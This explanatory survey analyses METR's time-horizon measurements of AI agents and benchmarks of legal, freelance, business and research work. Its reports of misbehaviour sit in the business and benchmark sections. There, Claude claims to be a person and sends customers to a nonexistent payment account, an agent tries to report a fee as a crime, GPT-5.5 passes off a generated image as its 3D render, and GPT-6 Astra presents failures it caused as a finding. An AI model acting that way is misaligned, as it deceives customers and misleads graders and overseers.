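$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

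Here $t$ is the length of the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the formula gives one half, so $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon.

Take GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figure of 25 minutes for 80% success. Together these imply a $\beta$ of about 0.815. For a task that takes a person eight hours, $t/h$ is 480/137, or about 3.5, and the predicted success rate is

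$$\frac{1}{1+3.5^{0.815}} \approx 0.26.$$

The same formula shows why the 80% horizon is so much shorter. For a success rate of 80%, $(t/h)^{\beta}$ has to be one quarter, so

$$h_{80} = h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5's curve is a little flatter, so its 80% horizon is less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A flat curve means an agent completes some tasks much longer than its horizon and fails at some much shorter ones.

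The 80% horizon comes from a curve with only two parameters, so it is not a separate measurement. METR (2026) points out that getting better at very long tasks can flatten a model's curve and so lower its 80% horizon, even if the model has become no worse at short tasks. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### What human time includes

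A long task, as METR uses the term, is close to a long chain of reasoning. Its typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems does not count as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could share the work. METR wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its announcement of the results, that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

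But human time also includes reading, typing and waiting for programs to run, and a hard step takes longer than an easy one. It also depends on what the person already knows. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to do a few repair jobs in METR's own code. Both groups made the same repairs, so most of the extra time probably went into learning the code. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

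The number of steps an agent takes to do an hour of human work varies. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions and often write a program in one go.

Tasks of equal length also differ greatly in difficulty. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips gave every attempt a 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all end the same way only about 3% of the time. GPT-5's results near its horizon thus depended mostly on which task it got, and much less on luck.

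### From two seconds to a working week

| Model | Year of release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The GPT-2 figure comes from Kwa and colleagues and the GPT-4 figure from Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For models released between 2019 and early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days). Growth then sped up, and in early 2026 the blog post *METR Time Horizons* put it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning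 took up a large share of computing spending.

The measurements became less certain as the horizons grew. *How to game the METR plot* gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and doubled the number that take eight hours or more, but *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) still had only 31 of these longer tasks. People had completed just five of the 31 under timed conditions, and the other lengths are estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

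On 20 November 2026, METR published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays the main results from The Information's report: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The predicted slowdown had not appeared in these results.

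The growth surprised even people who follow it closely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a median forecast that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that it would pass a working month, which they count as 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If it starts from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of 2027.

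### Ord's half-life model

The curve that METR fits describes how success falls with length without explaining why. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It applies the compounding formula to minutes of human time instead of steps, with the same risk of failure in every minute. The agent's chance of still being on track then decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% time horizon is its half-life:

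$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

If this model holds, the 50% horizon determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon is 32% as long, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth as long. An agent that succeeds half the time on a 12-hour task would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of up to about ten minutes.

The half-life model and METR's curve make similar predictions for GPT-5 near its horizon but very different ones for long tasks:

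| Length of task | METR's curve | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.5% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 24 hours | 13% | less than 0.1% |

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption of a constant failure rate and called it mechanistically implausible, since a two-day task is probably different in kind from a two-hour one. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the statistics of survival:

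$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, writing that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that they do better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon than the half-life model suggests.

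This second conclusion may also be wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve cannot show whether the failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. Suppose that an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half, and never changes during a task. On one-hour tasks its average success rate is

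$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 + 0.93) \approx 0.72.$$

A single half-life of about 2.1 hours would fit this result, but it predicts 4% success on ten-hour tasks. The true average is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easier ones. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the failure rate falls as the work goes on, although it is constant within each task. GPT-5's results on two-hour tasks suggest that real tasks do differ this much in difficulty.

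Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. Zhao describes an anonymous paper under review that used METR's repeated attempts for this purpose and found that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. But this method assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption in four experiments with two open reasoning models, using a task where a program could check each step. When Zhao asked for twice as many steps, accuracy fell even on the early steps that both versions shared. The longer task also came with longer lists in the prompt, and this extra reading accounted for the largest part of the drop.

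There is also an explanation that needs no chain of steps at all. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess player. In a Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the chance of winning is that player's share of the two strengths combined. If the agent's strength is $h$ and the task's is $t$, the agent succeeds with probability

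$$\frac{h}{h+t},$$

which is METR's curve with $\beta = 1$. On this view an eight-hour task is hard for an agent in the way that a strong opponent is hard to beat, and the failure need not come from the accumulation of small risks.

The success rates alone are not enough to choose between these explanations. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential decay curve and METR's curve to AI results on a collection of mathematical programming problems. The two curves produced almost identical model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

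### Are the tasks realistic?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR agrees with much of the first point. Its tasks have clear instructions, need little outside context and are scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the average task shows 3.2 of the 16 signs and none shows more than eight.

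Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but Kwa and colleagues report that success improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. Applying their method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real repairs to well-known open-source programs, they found an even shorter doubling time of around 70 days. But those repairs also have automatic tests, and according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR later found that maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that pass.

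*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own research. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. METR did not measure these horizons itself; Naam estimated them from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Naam acknowledges the objections that this index may not be the ideal measure and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. Neither objection obviously explains a factor of 30, so the horizon on METR's tasks is a poor guide to the length of task that an agent can complete in a company's daily work.

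### Uncertain horizons and a steady trend

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in October 2026. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, though it rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

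GPT-4's four-minute horizon lies in the flat region, so part of the growth that followed was less impressive than it looked. The criticism is weaker for the growth since GPT-5, when horizons were already well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The 80% horizons look less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that they are about ten times too long because METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length. Some tasks are much harder than that, and at 80% success they lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The same analysis finds that the correction changes forecasts of future horizons by at most about a year, because it lowers the whole curve without changing its slope.

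*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined the human completion times, including the sampling problem that Transformer raised. METR treats each time as exact, even though it is often based on a few attempts and excludes people who failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

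The doubling time should be more reliable than the horizons themselves. If all the human times were twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change it. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, and the published data cannot rule this out. The times for those tasks would then be too short for an ordinary expert, and the horizons of recent models would be too low compared with those of older ones.

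METR's own corrections have been smaller. Fixing a statistical mistake in March 2026 lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*.

### No fixed limit so far

A working week is about 72,000 times as long as GPT-2's two seconds, or about 16 doublings in seven years. Growth in horizons has sped up, whereas it should have started to level off if horizons were approaching a length that machine learning could not exceed. Even a tenfold error in the latest figure would remove only three or four of the doublings. So on self-contained software tasks with automatic scoring, agents have managed longer tasks later than shorter ones, but no range of lengths has yet stayed beyond their ability.

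Any given model still fails more often on longer tasks. It is unclear how much of this comes from the number of dependent steps, because longer tasks also tend to contain harder steps and more material to read.

Better recovery from errors may explain part of the growth in horizons. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a version of GPT-4 from late 2023 and 32 by o1. GPT-4's most common fault, in 12 cases, was repeating an action that had already failed. o1 did this only twice, although the tasks it failed were harder. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Mistakes in mental arithmetic or reasoning caused about a fifth of the failures in both models.

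Such recovery depends on feedback, which software provides unusually well because an agent can run its code and read the error message. Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents still struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to search for information. Training also favours tasks whose results can be checked. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, and that other work may not have sped up as much. Models still fell short of people on the tasks in METR's November update that depend on judgement.

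## Legal strategy and other professional work

Lawyers get feedback on their decisions much more slowly than programmers do. In 2017, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell expected machine learning to help lawyers classify documents, but they expected developing a winning legal strategy to be much harder to automate. They also named legal cases as a field where correct answers for training are difficult to obtain. Many civil disputes end in confidential settlements, so nobody learns what a court would have decided.

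### The links in a litigation strategy

A strategy for a civil lawsuit rests on a fairly short chain of judgements, each of which depends on earlier ones:

| Link | Question | Knowledge that may be in no file |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What happened? | What witnesses remember but have not yet told anyone |
| Claims | Which legal grounds fit the facts? | Little, since statutes and precedents are public |
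| Evidence | What can the client prove? | How a witness will come across in court |
| Opponent's replies | What will the other side argue? | What the opponent knows, and how long it can afford to fight |
| Settlement value | What is the least the client should accept? | How much the client fears delay, publicity or a total loss |

Suppose that a supplier is suing a former customer for $2 million. To win, it needs the judge to admit an internal email, which its lawyer considers 80% likely, and the jury to believe its former sales manager, which seems 75% likely if the email is in. Its chance of winning is then 60%. If each side would spend $300,000 on a trial, going to trial is worth

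$$0.6 \times 2{,}000{,}000 - 300{,}000 = 900{,}000$$

dollars to the supplier, while the customer can expect to lose $1.5 million. Any settlement between these amounts is better for both sides than a trial. Now suppose that the manager turns out to be evasive under questioning, and the jury is only 50% likely to believe him. The supplier's chance falls to 40% and the value of a trial to $500,000, so an offer of $700,000 that it should have refused becomes a good one.

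An LLM can do this calculation easily, but the answer goes wrong because of a single number, which a lawyer estimates by meeting the manager. In this example, missing knowledge is a bigger obstacle than the length of the reasoning. Lawyers get much of that knowledge by interviewing witnesses, the other legal task that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell considered hard for machine learning.

Legal strategy can also require longer reasoning, because each argument can draw a reply that the lawyer then has to answer. Chess has the same structure, but no program can simulate a judge or an opposing lawyer as exactly as it can simulate a game of chess.

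### Tests of legal work

The legal AI company Harvey released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reports that Harvey built it because, in the company's view, earlier legal tests measure short-horizon reasoning, such as reading a contract or answering a question about it. LAB has over 1,200 tasks from 24 practice areas. For each task, the model must produce a document ready for a lawyer to review. Experts wrote about 75,000 criteria for grading the results.

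In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) counted a task as passed only if the document met all of the task's criteria. Baruo (2026) reports in *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* that the leading models passed fewer than 10% of the tasks by this standard. Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5 passed 16.9% of the public tasks and 13.3% of a set that Harvey keeps private, according to Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Yet Fable 5 met an average of 92.0% of the criteria on the public tasks.

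The gap between 92% and 17% looks like the effect of compounding errors. LAB has about 60 criteria per task, and a model that met each one independently with a probability of 92% would pass a task of that size only 0.7% of the time:

$$0.92^{60} \approx 0.007$$

Fable 5's pass rate was about 25 times as high, partly because some tasks probably have few criteria and partly because its misses must have clustered in certain tasks. The criteria also differ from steps in a chain of reasoning, since a memo can leave out a filing deadline and still analyse the damages correctly. A lawyer's first draft might also miss one point in 60. The low pass rate is therefore good evidence that models rarely produce a complete, flawless legal document, but weak evidence that they lose track of a long argument.

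Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, started an independent version in July with 120 private tasks, including some on litigation. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that it applies the same all-or-nothing rule. Both versions grade documents against a list of required points, so a passing grade doesn't show whether the model's advice would have won the case.

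### Tasks that take a professional a few hours

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work, with 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Their former employers include law firms such as White & Case. Each task is a request, often with reference files, for a product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete one.

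For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, did at least as well as the human in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since ranked newer models on the public tasks, with Claude Fable 5 in first place in June, but its ratings compare models only with each other.

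Few of the failures that Patwardhan and colleagues recorded seem to come from a breakdown in long reasoning. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to the human version was that they did not follow the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting GPT-5 to convert its files to images and check them removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing entries, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human versions. They rated about 29% of the entries bad or catastrophic, and preferred 23% to the human versions.

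However, models did best on tasks that take an expert up to two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. The longer tasks may have come from different occupations or required harder file types, so this trend does not isolate the effect of the number of dependent steps.

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI, tests shorter tasks in more realistic surroundings. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks written by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. For each task, an AI agent works in one of 33 simulated workplaces, each with its own files and software. One legal task asks whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law. The agent is given documents about the breach, along with files on an unrelated client and other countries' privacy laws. An LLM checks the agent's answer against a list of facts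 that the answer should contain.

The best scores at launch were 27.3% for banking, 25.9% for law and 22.7% for consulting. The tasks are short. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a rival test, reports that these banking tasks take humans an average of 1.36 hours and that only 17% of them require a file. Most of the rest require only a written answer.

### Freelance projects with many parts

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a test made up of 240 whole projects, most of them completed jobs bought from freelancers. The projects include architecture, video animation, product design and music. Half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of its features, took 60 hours. The animations depend on the model, so a mistake in its shape would appear in all five.

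Three evaluators compared each AI product with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by majority vote. The best agent of October 2025 managed 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems into four categories, and one product could have several:

| Problem | Share of AI products |
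|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% |

The inconsistencies are the closest to a failure on a long chain of reasoning, because one part of a project does not match another, as when a house changed its appearance between two views. They were also the least common problem. Many of the other problems came from poor perception or a lack of checking, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues thought that many failures occurred because agents could not check their own work, especially when that meant looking at a design or trying out a game.

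Scores have since risen quickly:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last three figures come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Part of the rise is due to better test conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had only one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the later setup, which allows up to 24 hours, provides over 30 professional programs and adds a second agent that criticises the work until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The models also improved, since Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in this setup, although it had a larger budget.

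People still have to grade the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that matched the overall human pass rate on older models, but it gave GPT-5.5 17.9% when human evaluators gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its 3D model was crude and misshapen, and it made the attractive picture with an image generator, which a judge can detect only by opening the 3D file.

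In February 2026, Brand and Burnham attributed the low scores on these projects to long completion times and to models' general weakness with images, sound and video. The Center for AI Safety later tested the first explanation by grouping the projects by how long the freelancer had taken. For the three newest models at that point, the success rate was flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art and programming projects that take a person hours. Human time is an imperfect measure of dependent steps because much of the work on a long animation, for example, consists of small adjustments that hardly affect each other. Even so, if long chains of reasoning were the main reason for failure, the models should have failed more often on longer projects.

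Scores on the three benchmarks also show no clear relationship with task length. In February 2026, the best scores were 30% on APEX-Agents (tasks of about two hours), 74% on GDPval (tasks of seven hours) and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. The benchmarks define success differently, and Mercor's reviewers revised their tasks to make them harder for models. Both differences are reasons not to judge difficulty by hours alone.

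### Running a small business

The operator of a vending machine orders stock, sets prices and collects the money. Each step takes little reasoning, but the decisions affect one another for months, so running the business is a good test of whether a model stays coherent. In early 2025, the company Andon Labs built a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500, pays a small daily fee and tries to make a profit. A run can take more than 20 million tokens.

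Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically an agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, then treated the resulting confusion as an emergency. One assumed goods had arrived before they had, decided the business had failed and tried to report the continuing daily fee as a crime. Agents rarely recovered. The breakdowns look more like self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes make further ones more likely, than a lack of memory space. Memory was probably not the cause because the breakdowns showed no clear relationship to when the context window filled up.

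This is some of the better evidence that length alone can be an obstacle, because every decision is easy and the agent can look up what it needs. Later models handle the simulation much better, but more capable models do not always make more profit. According to Agentpedia, Fable 5's best final balance was $5,680, slightly less than the older Opus 4.8's $5,787. The *System Card* adds that Fable 5 did best at its high reasoning setting, not at the maximum.

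In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop, a small self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office, for about a month in spring 2025. It found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers through the company's chat software, but it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. At one point it claimed to be a person who would make deliveries in a blazer. It also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to the staff discount, it announced an end to discounts but was offering them again within days.

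Some of these failures, such as the return of the discounts, depended on the length of the experiment. Others could have happened on the first day, since checking a purchase price before quoting a sale price takes one step, and giving in to a persuasive customer is a failure of judgement.

In a second phase, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including records of customers and stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop mostly stopped losing money, although employees could still talk the models into bad deals. The models and the procedures changed together, so either or both could have caused the improvement. But a human business would use similar procedures, and they work by making the agent look things up, without requiring it to reason for longer.

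### Why people still do most hour-long work

In spring 2025, when METR's time horizon for the best models was about an hour, Epoch AI asked in *Where is my ten-minute AGI?* why people were still doing so much work that takes less than an hour. Emails, for example, usually take a few minutes to write, and models had been able to write good ones for years. The essay offers three possible explanations: test tasks are unrepresentative, real work needs higher reliability, and real tasks are hard to separate from their context.

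The data support the point about unrepresentative tasks. METR's measure came almost entirely from software, and a horizon measured in one field is a poor guide to another. A similar calculation for chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. The essay also cites a test of simple computer use on which people needed a median of 112 seconds and the best systems succeeded only about 40% of the time. That result is out of date, since Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 on part of a newer version of the test. But the Remote Labor Index still shows quick tasks that models fail and slow ones that they finish. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for those benchmarks. Success on long tasks in one field therefore does not guarantee success on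 short tasks in another, but none of this evidence shows that long reasoning is the obstacle.

Reliability is more closely related to task length. Epoch AI calculated that a model that succeeds at one-hour tasks half the time would succeed 99% of the time only at tasks shorter than a minute. For a model that succeeds half the time at tasks lasting a working week, the same kind of calculation gives a 99% limit of roughly 9 to 24 minutes, depending on how steeply success falls with length. These figures are very uncertain, and people are not 99% reliable either. Those who attempted METR's one-hour tasks succeeded only about half the time, though some lacked the expertise or gave up early.

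The cost of checking may matter more than the error rate. Patwardhan and colleagues considered an expert who lets a model try a task once, reviews the result and does the work again if it is not good enough. If the model takes $M$ minutes, the review $R$ and the expert's own work $H$, and the model's work is good enough with probability $w$, the expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H.$$

An expert needed 404 minutes on average, and a review took 109. GPT-5 won 39% of comparisons and was about 90 times as fast as the expert, so the model's time, $M$, is about 4.5 minutes. The total is about 360 minutes, which makes the expert only 1.12 times as fast as before. If the model's work were always good enough but someone still spent 109 minutes checking it, the expert would be 3.6 times as fast. Reviews should get faster with practice, but the calculation leaves out the harm from serious mistakes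 that the reviewer misses. A program can check a software change or a proof in far less time, which is one reason long tasks in those fields were easier to automate.

Missing context has the most direct experimental support as a cause of failure. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the GDPval prompts to 42% of their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the same tasks, mainly because it struggled to work out what they required. Low scores on APEX-Agents suggest that models can also struggle when the context is present but buried among irrelevant files.

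Epoch AI's examples depend on knowledge that is not in any file. To answer an email about a job, a model would have to know whether the recipient wants the job. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would need to know what people said in the room. These gaps resemble the unwritten links in a litigation strategy, and even a model with perfect reasoning could not fill them without asking someone. Benchmarks mostly omit such situations. GDPval excludes tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Their scores therefore probably overstate how much of a profession a model could take over by itself. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, none met its standard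 for employees.

People may also still do some hour-long work themselves because they have not tried giving it to AI. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes the use of AI at work as widespread but shallow. In a 2025 survey cited by Epoch AI, 58% of the people who never used AI at work said the tools were not helpful, required or used in their job, while 14% said they did not understand them. By their own account, then, lack of skill with the tools is only a small part of why they don't use them.

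The more steps a project has, the more context someone has to write down and pass on. In principle, a company could divide any long job into one-minute tasks and give them all to a model, but Epoch AI points out that each task then depends on what happened in the others, and it becomes hard to tell which one caused a bad result. MAKER avoided this on the Tower of Hanoi because the position of 20 disks contained everything the next step needed. In a lawsuit, a model drafting a settlement letter needs context such as why the client distrusts the other side, what the judge said at the last hearing and which argument the lawyers are holding back.

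## Research judgement

Research judgement is the ability to choose a question worth studying, design a study that can answer it, and tell which findings matter. Feedback on it comes late, if at all. A lawyer learns whether a strategy worked when the case ends, but a researcher who chooses a poor question may never find out, because nobody does the better study for comparison. Experts also disagree about what counts as success. For example, the Fields medallists who criticised AI companies for using famous problems as a benchmark care more about understanding than about solutions.

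Research judgement is now the leading candidate for work that resists automation. Models can prove famous conjectures, and at AI companies they do much of the technical work of research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the company's agents as an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on and which findings to follow up, and they decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

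OpenAI also sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing a direction to communicating the findings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that researchers increasingly used agents across these phases between January and August 2026, but rarely for high-level planning. This shows what researchers delegate, which may be less than the agents could do. Researchers may prefer to choose the question themselves, or may not want to risk months of computing time on an agent's choice.

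### Designing tests and scoring arguments

Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgement in METR's November 2026 update. In one task, models designed new tests of what AI systems can do, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 perform at a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

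These two statements can both be true, because a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use. On that reading, models went from inadequate to barely adequate within a year but have not yet produced a design of practical value.

Designing an evaluation takes judgement. The designer has to pick an ability that matters and that existing tests miss, set the difficulty so that current models neither all pass nor all fail, and make sure that models can't score well without having the ability. Many mistakes appear only after someone has built the test and run models on it, which can take weeks, whereas a compiler rejects faulty code within seconds.

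In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A similar benchmark, LMCA, from the non-profit Redwood Research, compares the scores that experts and models give to over a thousand arguments from decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, reports rapid improvement over the last three years. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match human experts in the first half of 2028.

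Scoring one argument is a short task compared with a proof or a software project, so the length of the reasoning probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores. The standard is also the experts' opinion, so a model that notices a flaw they missed would lose points for it.

### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its employees do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. Its staff graded the results by the standard they expect of human work, with 100% meaning that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong reported averages of 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task,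 though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

Part of this result comes from the choice of tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

The models did better when the task was clearly defined. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. When GPT-6 Astra tested other models in one pilot experiment, it gave them too small a token budget (the amount of text each could produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the tested models can do.

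Avoiding this mistake takes only a short chain of reasoning. If a run reaches its limit without giving an answer, the limit may be the problem, and checking a few of the failed runs would probably have shown this. The same model got 49 of 50 long physics calculations right, so it can carry out many dependent steps, but here it failed to question a surprising result.

In the November round, Hong found that models reused existing ideas in research tasks, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This preference may explain why they relied on first attempts, since a model that rates its first draft highly is less likely to revise it. In that case, longer reasoning would help only if the model also judged its own work more accurately.

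### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measures how well the company's agents do the research tasks that employees give them. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On METR's tasks, the best models succeed about half the time at work that takes a person a working week, which is more than ten times as long. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret this gap. One likely reason for the gap is that colleagues' requests often leave things unsaid, unlike METR's instructions.

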